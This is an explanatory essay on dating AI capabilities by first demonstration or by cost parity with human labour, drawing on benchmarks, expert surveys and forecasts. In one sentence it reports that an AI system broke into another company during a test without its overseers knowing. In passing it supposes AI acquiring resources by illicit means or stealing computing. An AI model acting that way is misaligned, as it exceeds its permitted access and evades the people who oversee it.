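# Dating an AI Capability: First Demonstration or Cost Parity with Human Labour

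## The two dates and what each one marks

Dating an AI capability means naming the day AI reached a stated level of skill at a task. One convention uses the day any system first reaches that level, however much the run costs. The other uses the day AI can first do the work for no more than a person would charge. Forecasters use these dates to estimate how quickly AI goes from beginner to expert, and whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. The two conventions can give different estimates from the same history.

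In an invented example, a bookkeeper reconciles a small firm's monthly accounts for $100 and gets 90 sets out of 100 fully right. In January 2031 a laboratory builds an equally accurate system, but the computing costs $10,000 per set. The price then falls, and in January 2033 the firm can buy machine work of the same quality for $100.

The **first-demonstration date**, here January 2031, is the earliest date on which any AI system verifiably reaches a stated skill level, whatever it costs. The **cost-parity date**, here January 2033, is the earliest date on which AI delivers an acceptable result at that skill level for no more than a human would cost. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and the two dates follow that distinction. The parity lag is the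 time between them, here two years.

### Range, crossing time, takeoff and inference compute

The *human skill range* is the span from beginner to best human performance in a domain. In the board game Go, ratings run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan professional. *Crossing time* is the number of years AI takes to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Go programs had reached beginner level by 1987 and played at a superhuman level in 2017, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a crossing time of more than 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) gives shorter times for other domains: about twenty years to reach a high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and three years to go from untrained to trained human performance on the image-classification test ImageNet.

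Analysts also try to date the crossing for many skills at once. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that the leading models passed average humans on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, but warns that data on human performance are sparse.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds humans. Its speed and smoothness are disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that how widely human cognitive ability varies determines how much time remains once AI is capable enough to affect the economy.

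*Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses each time somebody runs it, as opposed to the computation used to train it. An operator can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Both methods cost more and tend to improve results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and found that performance rose with effort. One model can therefore perform at several levels of skill on the same day, depending on how much the user will pay for a run.

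### Skill as a function of time and budget

Let q(t, b) be the best skill obtainable from AI at time t for a budget of b per task. "Best" means best across every system in existence, so q belongs to the whole state of the technology and not to any one model. With a larger budget a buyer can always do at least as well, since nothing forces the buyer to spend all of it. For the invented bookkeeping task, q might look like this, with skill as the number of accounts fully right out of 100:

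| Date | Budget of $100 | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | 60 | 76 | 90 |
| January 2032 | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| January 2033 | 90 | 94 | 96 |

Write s for the skill level in question, here 90, and h for the price of a human who works at that level, here $100. Then:

- the first-demonstration date for s is the earliest t at which q(t, b) ≥ s for some budget b, however large;
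- the cost-parity date for s is the earliest t at which q(t, h) ≥ s.

In the table, the first-demonstration date is the first row where any cell reaches 90, and the cost-parity date is the first row where the $100 column reaches 90.

Cost parity can never come before first demonstration, because AI that reaches s at the human's price has reached s at some price, which is all a first demonstration requires. This holds whatever happens to prices or technology. It also holds for evidence, since proof that a machine does the job for $100 includes proof that a machine does the job. Parity may never arrive if the price of the skill falls for a while and then settles above h.

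The ARC Prize Foundation's December 2024 test of o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, gives two points on q for a single date. The foundation used 100 puzzles from its abstract-reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the system solved 75.7% of them with 6 samples per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. People did the puzzles for roughly $5 each. If s is 85%, the score the foundation required for its grand prize, o3-preview reached it at about 900 times the human price but fell short at about five times.

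Those prices are rough. ARC Prize revised them twice, each time using the list price of a different OpenAI model. The cheaper o3-preview score also may not be the best that $26 could buy that month. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. A parity date has to take account of the cheapest system with the skill, which may not be one that set a record. The price of a fixed level of skill can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) put the cost of reaching o3-preview's level at roughly one 390th of what it had been a year earlier.

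The budget b has to cover the full cost of getting an acceptable result, including failed attempts and checking, and this can reverse the comparison with human labour. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper than human professionals when they counted only the cost of running the model. But graders preferred its work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time. With the cost of having an expert review each output and redo the rejected ones included, using the model cost about a tenth more than giving the job straight to the expert.

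Fixed costs also complicate the parity date. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) states the parity condition for a firm: full automation is feasible if an AI system that performs at the required level costs no more to deploy than the human labour it replaces. The analysis includes the fixed costs of developing and deploying the system. A firm with a million accounts to reconcile can spread these costs over far more work than a firm with twelve, so it may reach parity years earlier.

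For h, the relevant human is someone who works at skill s, rather than an average worker or the most expensive expert available. Wages also change. If competition from machines pushes the bookkeeper's fee down to $70, a machine that costs $80 has not reached parity, although it would have at the old fee.

### When the two dates coincide

The dates fall on the same day if the first system good enough for the task already costs no more than a person. In symbols, q(t, h) ≥ s holds at the first-demonstration date, so the parity lag is zero.

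The two dates can easily coincide where AI is cheap long before it is good. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks. The people charged $24.79 per task on average, while an agent cost $0.94 when it ran on GPT-4o and $2.39 when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer could have spent ten times as much on either agent and still paid less than the human's fee, but the agents' work was not yet as good. If a later model closes that gap at close to those prices, it will reach cost parity on the same day it first demonstrates the capability.

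OpenAI described such a case when it released GPT‑5.2 on 11 December 2025. The company called it its first model to perform at or above a human expert level on GDPval. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, and it produced that work for less than 1% of the professional's cost. By these figures, OpenAI's first model to reach expert level also cost far less than a human. The claim is the company's own, and it depends on counting ties, since clear wins made up 49.8% of comparisons. OpenAI also recommended using the model with human oversight, which adds to the cost. In the original GDPval study, an expert's review cost $86 on average, against $361 for doing the task. Adding a review at that rate would bring the total to about a quarter of the human price, not counting the cost of redoing rejected work. The model would still meet cost parity,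 but its advantage would be much smaller than a hundredfold.

Even when models are cheap, cost parity can lag behind the first demonstration. A laboratory that wants to be first can raise the inference budget until a system succeeds, as happened with o3-preview, so the first demonstration comes at a price no customer would pay. Without that expensive run, the first success would have come later and at a lower cost. The lag therefore depends partly on how much developers choose to spend on early demonstrations.

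### Parity and adoption

Neither date marks when the machine comes into wide use. That depends on price, but also on law, habit and the work of fitting a new tool into an organisation.

*Cost-competitive availability* comes before adoption and means cost parity plus access, so that buyers can obtain the capability at that price and in useful quantity. A developer may run a system in-house at a competitive cost without selling it. Sarma and colleagues point to legal, regulatory and strategic constraints that can keep a capability inside the organisation that built it. Sometimes the product on sale is a different system from the one demonstrated. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* records that when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the public model differed from the o3-preview tested the previous December.

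Even a machine that is cheaper and on open sale may find no takers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm that adds a penalty for risk to the cost of each worker, human or machine. The firm switches to the machine only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR,

where C′ and C are the costs of the machine and the human, R′ and R are the risks that come with each, and λ is the weight the firm puts on risk. Suppose the bookkeeping machine drops to $60 in 2034, while the bookkeeper still charges $100. If the owner regards the machine's extra risk as equivalent to a $50 loss per set of accounts, the machine's effective cost is $110 and the bookkeeper keeps the job. Some analysts would count expected losses from errors in the price of an acceptable result, which would move the parity date itself to a later year. Either choice is defensible, but whoever assigns the date should state it, because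 the same $50 must not delay both parity and adoption.

There has been no standard interval between parity and wide use. Electricity, airplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to the regulatory, cultural and procedural changes these technologies required. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues, who cite that figure, doubt that it applies to AI, because cloud services can deliver software almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

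Adoption can come before cost parity. A firm that needs its accounts by morning might pay $300, more than a person would charge, for a machine that works through the night. Only the first demonstration has to come before adoption at a given skill level.

For these reasons, writers who want to date a capability usually try to keep adoption out of the definition. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts records that the instructions included "Think feasibility, not adoption," so this parity standard does not require deployment. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, also leaves deployment out of its scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Decoder's summary, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*,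 a system earns its level by demonstrating the required performance.

### Why the choice affects speed and continuity

The crossing time is the date AI reaches champion level minus the date it reaches beginner level. If the parity lag is the same at both levels, dating by cost parity instead of first demonstration moves both dates equally and leaves the crossing time unchanged. If the lags differ, the crossing time gets longer or shorter. A beginner's hour also costs less than a champion's, so AI has to be cheaper to reach parity at beginner level.

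Whether progress looks continuous depends on which curve an analyst draws. The best skill available at any price can jump because one laboratory spends a thousand times more on a single run, even if the skill that $100 buys stays the same. A sharp price cut can raise the $100 curve without any new record. Smooth progress in skill can also produce a sudden change in usefulness. Freedom to Tinker (2018) describes a simple model in which AI adds no value to a task until it overtakes people, then adds most of its value within a short period, so the graph looks like a step over a long time-frame. That model compares only performance. If cost is included, the bookkeeping machine's step comes in 2033 or soon after, because in 2031 nobody gains by paying $10,000 for work that a bookkeeper does for $100.

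## Deciding which date answers the question at hand

The right date for the bookkeeping machine, January 2031 or January 2033, depends on why somebody wants to know. AI Impacts (2014, last revised 2022) matches each of several common questions to one of two ideas of human-level AI. Human-level AI at any cost is relevant to how people will respond to such a machine, and to whether the machine would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost is relevant to machines replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and legitimate AI development turning into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

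The two ideas also differ in whether speed matters. A machine that takes a year to do a day's work can still count as human-level if cost is ignored, but nobody could use it to replace a worker.

In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote that people often imagine the two events happening at the same time, apparently because they do not distinguish the concepts. She thought a machine that reproduces human cognitive behaviour at any cost could plausibly arrive years before one that does so as cheaply as a human, and that the earlier machine should arguably be much less exciting economically. She did not estimate how many years would separate them.

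One way to choose a date is to ask for the most somebody would pay for the result, b*. The date that matters to them is the earliest t at which q(t, b*) ≥ s, where q(t, b) is, as before, the best skill that a budget of b per task can buy at time t. An employer who can hire a person for h has b* = h, which gives the cost-parity date. Someone who asks only whether a machine can do the job at all has no maximum, which gives the first-demonstration date. Many buyers have a finite maximum above h, so their date falls between these two.

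### The case for the first-demonstration date

The first demonstration shows that machines can do a task, whatever the price. Its date is also the same everywhere, whereas the date of cost parity depends on local wages, so the same machine can reach parity in a high-wage city years before it does in a low-wage one.

The date of first demonstration also gives the earliest warning. Somebody who watches only what $100 can buy learns about the bookkeeping machine in January 2033, when firms can already switch to it. Following the records reveals it two years earlier, which leaves time to retrain staff or write rules. The warning is imprecise because nobody yet knows how long the price will take to fall.

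Recent events fit AI Impacts' view that public reaction follows ability. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026 describes two years in which most attention went to AI's economic potential and economic risks. Fears of catastrophe then reached the wider public within about two months, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers running it knowing. The reaction would probably have been the same whether the attack cost more or less than hiring a human hacker.

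A single success can also be worth far more than a human would charge for the work. Suppose a criminal gang expects $5 million from one break-in. A human specialist would charge $50,000 and an AI run costs $500,000. At ten times the human's price, the AI is far from cost parity, yet the gang would still make $4.5 million by using it.

The gang could hire the specialist instead, so the argument works only where people with the skill are scarce, refuse the work, or cannot do enough of it. A gang that wants to attack a hundred companies at once may not find a hundred specialists. No mathematician can sell a proof of a famous unsolved problem on demand, so the human price h has no definite value and cost parity has no definite date. A sponsor who would pay $1 million for the proof should use that sum as b*. Governments reasoned similarly about the first nuclear weapons, which they wanted for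 what one bomb could do, not for cheap explosive energy.

Even for dangerous uses, the date when a machine can do the task "at any cost" is an early bound. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for $10 billion a year should count as human-level. Such a machine could do harm, but each additional copy would need another $10 billion worth of computing a year, whether its operator bought the computing or the machine stole it. That scarcity also matters for takeoff, and Toby Ord's argument about the price of the first human-level systems is based on it.

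### The case for the cost-parity date

In January 2031 the bookkeeping machine is far too expensive to replace anyone, so we can infer little about bookkeepers' jobs from its first demonstration. At cost parity, firms with similar accounts can all switch to the machine without losing money, so replacement can happen at scale. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first of AI Impacts' expert surveys, justifies its definition of advanced AI on these grounds, arguing that AI would have profound social consequences if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively.

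The argument about growth is similar. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* forecasts that human-level AI would probably raise growth rates at least tenfold and push human wages down, probably very far. Machine labour might speed up growth because companies can add computers much faster than a society can raise and educate workers. But in a competitive market, an hour of work is worth roughly what a person charges for it. A machine that costs ten times as much loses money every hour it runs, and adding more machines increases the loss.

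The cost of AI researchers affects when an intelligence explosion could begin. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on 200 researchers at $500,000 each. If an equally good AI researcher costs $5 million a year to run, the same budget buys only 20, and switching would slow the laboratory down. At $50,000 a year, the budget buys 2,000. This is presumably why AI Impacts specifies *legitimate* development, since a project that covers its own costs has to consider how AI and human costs compare. Cost parity is a less strict threshold here than in bookkeeping, though. If the laboratory cannot find a 201st researcher of the same quality, it may be willing to pay more than $500,000 a year for an AI one, and the speed-up could begin before AI reaches parity with ordinary salaries.

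Machines can also start replacing workers before they reach cost parity at human skill. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. In the bookkeeping example, some owners might accept 80 correct sets out of 100 if each set cost $10. An analyst dating the first job losses should therefore set s at the lowest quality buyers will accept, which may be below the usual human standard.

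### Reporting both dates or the whole price curve

An analyst can also avoid the choice by publishing both dates or the full table of q(t, b). With the full table, readers can look up the date for their own b*. For example, a firm that would pay $1,000 per set to meet a filing deadline would find January 2032 in the bookkeeping table, a date that differs from both the first-demonstration and cost-parity dates.

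The dates of first demonstration and cost parity are enough to answer many questions. A larger budget never buys less skill, so a buyer willing to pay at least the human wage, h, can first get the capability somewhere between those two dates. Only questions about prices below h require more of the curve.

The full curve takes a lot of data. Even the small bookkeeping table has nine entries, and each one requires finding the best system at that price on that date. Surveys face a similar problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. To keep the survey short, they asked each respondent about only four of 39 narrow tasks, which still yielded about 250 estimates per task. Splitting each task into three price levels would have either left about 80 estimates per level or required three times as many questions.

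Giving several dates is also less clear, because a forecasting question needs one condition that everyone can check, and readers can pick whichever date suits their argument.

Stating the budget beside a single estimate takes very little effort. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does this for a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The post tentatively estimates that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% time horizon on a class of easily checked software tasks is between a month and several years, if the AI's total budget is roughly what a human would cost for the same work. The range is wide and rests on the author's judgement of several demonstrations, but readers know that it applies to AI at roughly human cost.

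### How to tell which date a forecast uses

One way to test a forecast is to imagine that somebody unveils a system tomorrow that does the work at a thousand times the human price. The forecast concerns a first demonstration if this system would fulfil it, and has a price condition if the system would be too expensive to count. The test has to use the exact question that forecasters answered, because summaries often leave out the price.

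The expert surveys show why. Grace and colleagues kept the earlier surveys' standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which unaided machines must do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. A system that costs a thousand times as much as human labour fails that standard, so this is a forecast of cost parity, or of slightly more than parity, since "more cheaply" rules out an equal price. The aggregate answer in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. But the paper's abstract describes this as the chance of machines "outperforming humans in every possible task," with no mention of price. In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date moved up to 2042, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

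The narrow-task questions in the 2023 survey instead asked respondents to estimate when each task would be "feasible," meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. None of the 39 task descriptions mentions a price, but several limit other resources. For example, a machine must fold laundry as fast as the median clothing-store employee, or beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. The thousand-times system would meet most of these descriptions, provided a rich laboratory could afford to build it. The estimated dates are close to first-demonstration dates but can be earlier, because a task can count as feasible before any laboratory has implemented it.

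The survey also asked when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, would become fully automatable, and it again applied the "more cheaply" condition. Grace and colleagues plot tasks, occupations and HLMI on one chart. The gap on that chart between AI writing a publishable machine-learning paper and AI replacing AI researchers therefore reflects the added price condition as well as the extra skill.

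Surveys can define the same term differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used "high-level machine intelligence" in their survey of 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later online edition of their paper, defines it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition has no price condition, so the thousand-times system would meet it.

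The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, chose a price ceiling above parity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
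- Its inference cost is no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

A system could meet the price condition well before cost parity. If a person charges $100, the condition allows $500 of computing, and it does not count the cost of checking the work. But a system that a laboratory kept to itself would not meet the definition, however cheap it was. The institute's post also has a footnote with a shorter definition that omits price, so a reader who relied on the footnote would assign the forecast to the wrong date.

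The price condition is much tighter in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It forecasts a "superhuman coder," which a company develops internally and need not sell. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that can do the coding in AI research. The definition also requires that the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and that each agent finishes tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

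Lifland and Jurkovic summarise these conditions as 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best human researchers. But the most each agent can cost in dollars depends on the company's computing budget. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and spends $10 billion a year on computing. It must run 30,000 agents for $500 million a year, or about $16,700 each. If its computing budget doubles, each agent can cost up to about $33,300, so the milestone becomes easier to reach even though wages have not changed and agents have not become cheaper.

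Some forecasts account for price only indirectly. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now forecasts an "Automated Coder," which it defines as an AI so valuable to the leading company that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company would consider the cost of running the AI when making that choice, but the definition sets no price per task. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The post then adds a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. The gap covers release, regulation and training for particular uses. The post does not mention price there, but any wait for AI to become affordable would have to fall within that gap.

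Other forecasts cannot be matched to either date because they do not clearly define what they predict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists this as a weakness of the predictions that AI company leaders made in January 2025.

The table sets out the clearest definitions, with h as the human price.

| Forecast | Skill | Price ceiling | Access for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, HLMI | Most professions, as well as a typical human | None | Not required |
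| Grace and colleagues, narrow tasks | Varies by task | What a top laboratory can afford | Not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th-percentile professional, non-physical work | 5h, inference only | Required |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Below h | Not required |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, superhuman coder | All coding in AI research, at 30 times the speed of the best engineer | 5% of the company's computing budget; roughly h/30 | Not required |

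### Why different price conditions make forecasts hard to compare

Suppose three forecasters agree on every number in the bookkeeping machine's table. One gives the date it will work at up to 100 times the human price, which is January 2031. Another allows up to 10 times and answers January 2032, and the third requires parity and answers January 2033. A reader who sees only the years will think they disagree. Two forecasters who both say 2032 do disagree if one means at any price and the other means at the human price, because the second expects faster progress.

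To convert a forecast that uses one price ceiling into a forecast that uses another, an analyst has to know how long the price of the skill takes to fall from the first ceiling to the second. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this for coding. Lifland's median estimate was that an AI matching humans on cost and speed would take 6.9 months to become 30 times cheaper and faster, at the 2024 pace of AI progress. His 80% interval ran from 1 month to 48. Jurkovic expected 6 months, and FutureSearch forecasters expected 13.5. In another version of the model, the adjustment shrank to 4 months because the AI systems in the underlying tests already cost less than people. The same condition can therefore add a few months or several years to a forecast, depending on the starting price and who makes the estimate.

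Two forecasts rarely differ only in price. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The expert survey's latest date for HLMI is earlier, 2042, even though HLMI covers physical work and demands a lower price, and is harder to reach on those two points. The price conditions therefore cannot explain the earlier date. Part of the explanation may be that the panel's AGI must be on sale and that a majority of panellists must agree it exists. The two groups also contain different people, who answered more than a year apart.

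Wording can move a date by decades even when the price condition stays the same. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, again "better and more cheaply" than by human workers. The answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for all tasks. They do not know why, but suggest that some respondents may have read the question about occupations as requiring adoption, although its instructions ruled that out. Sarma and colleagues also describe the estimate as requiring economic deployment. The form of the question matters too. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

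In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview about the first survey, Filan asked whether such large effects left any reason to pay attention to the results. Grace replied that they should reduce confidence quite a lot, though averaging over many wordings might still help. She also said that the wording people usually choose produces the earliest dates of the four main versions her team tried.

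The same difficulty affects pooled forecasts. FutureSearch tracks how well-known forecasters have changed their minds, using a shared definition under which machines can do most cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its author admits that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* adds that even the same person may use different definitions at different times.

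AI Futures Project's forecasts show how this can distort a trend. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. The group attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI will speed up AI research before that point. But it had also changed the milestone from the superhuman coder, which included conditions on cost and speed, to the Automated Coder, so the difference between the old and new dates reflects both a change of opinion and a change of milestone.

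## Dating the first demonstration

An analyst who wants to date a first demonstration should settle six points in this order, before looking at any results:

1. the task and the skill level;
2. the human group that defines the level;
3. the success rate;
4. the help and tools the system may use;
5. the budget;
6. the outside check.

Making a condition stricter can only leave the date unchanged or make it later, because a system that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one. Someone who already knows the results can pick the conditions that give the date they want, so whoever sets the date should choose the conditions before seeing the results.

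### The task and the skill level

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and AI systems have solved some of them. "AI solves an open Erdős problem" is a poor milestone because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous and the subject of numerous papers before OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it. An analyst who accepts any open problem will get an earlier date than one who requires a famous one.

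The term "open problem" also needs a definition. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* records that the model had found ten existing papers. The claim would set a date only if "open" meant that a catalogue listed the problem as unsolved, rather than that nobody had published a solution.

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 68 conjectures with no known solution as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them. He included only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. He calls the choice personal and subjective.

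To solve a FrontierMath Erdős problem, an AI system must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A system may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark, which makes the date of first demonstration later than it would be for mathematical skill alone.

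### The human comparison group

Chess and Go have player ratings, so an analyst can specify the human level exactly. Most tasks have no such ratings, and whether a system has reached human level can depend on which group of people it is compared with.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the benchmark's scale. A system that scores 60% would therefore beat the average tester but still fall well short of the successful players. OpenAI's own models are scored on this benchmark, so an analyst who relies on the 48% figure should recompute it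 from the published game logs.

An open problem has no human score to match. Solving one doesn't prove that the AI is better than every mathematician, since few people may have tried the problem, or somebody may have been about to solve it. "A result worth publishing in a leading journal" is a safer description of the level than "superhuman."

### The success rate and unreported attempts

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

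1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a laboratory makes 200 attempts (k), it has an 87% chance of at least one success, which it can announce without reporting the failures.

Whether one success should count as a demonstration depends on how easily someone can recognise it. A computer can check 200 attempted proofs and keep the correct one, so the failures add to the cost of the proof but do not invalidate it. A bookkeeping system that gets one set of accounts right in 200 has not shown a useful skill if nobody can tell which set is right.

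Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several times on many of the Erdős conjectures. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. Five problems count as solved if one success is enough, three if the model must succeed at least half the time, and two if it must succeed every time. Five is only 7% of the list, so these runs show when a model could solve some problem of this kind, but not when one could solve most of them.

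Pooling attempts also raises scores on ordinary tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. It solved slightly different problems each time, for a combined total of eight, or 17%. With a threshold of 15%, the model would pass only if the two runs were pooled.

Outsiders usually cannot make this kind of count. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of such evidence in 2026 that "successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an early version of Astra. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

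In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a reliable success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and a family may not correspond to one of the problems it posed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

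### Help, tools and the surrounding software

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models: it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

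| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter run also cost less, so the run that sets a record is not always the most expensive one.

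OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it studied its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

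If the threshold is 90%, Astra reached it on 3 September if the analyst allows the provider's software, but did not reach it if everyone must use the Standard harness. If the threshold is 60%, the date is 3 September either way. A model together with its software is an AI system, so the 99.9% score should count unless the stated task rules the software out. The Standard score is still worth publishing because it compares different companies' models under the same conditions.

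Comparing scores from the two harnesses gives a false picture of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through its own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points rather than 92.

Help can also come from people. Epoch's agents worked on the Erdős conjectures without human guidance or internet access, though they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The conditions were less clear for OpenAI's internal system, which the company announced in September had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the company began after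 hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had resolved a related problem. Such a rumour is a hint about which problems are within reach. Infobae adds that the two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The dispute affects the date for an analyst who requires an unaided solution.

Training data is the hardest kind of help to rule out. A model that has seen a test problem and its answer may recall the answer, which would make the date too early. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the GPT-5 Pro test, with their solutions. A cautious analyst would rely on the 20 that Epoch held back, although OpenAI's access does not show that it trained on the other 28. Open problems avoid this difficulty until somebody solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath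 Erdős* (2026) confirms that, as of 29 October, every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any solution to the 68 conjectures.

### The budget

A first demonstration counts regardless of what it cost. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, likewise tests peak performance regardless of cost. The analyst should still record what was spent, because published results often come with a spending limit that changes which results count.

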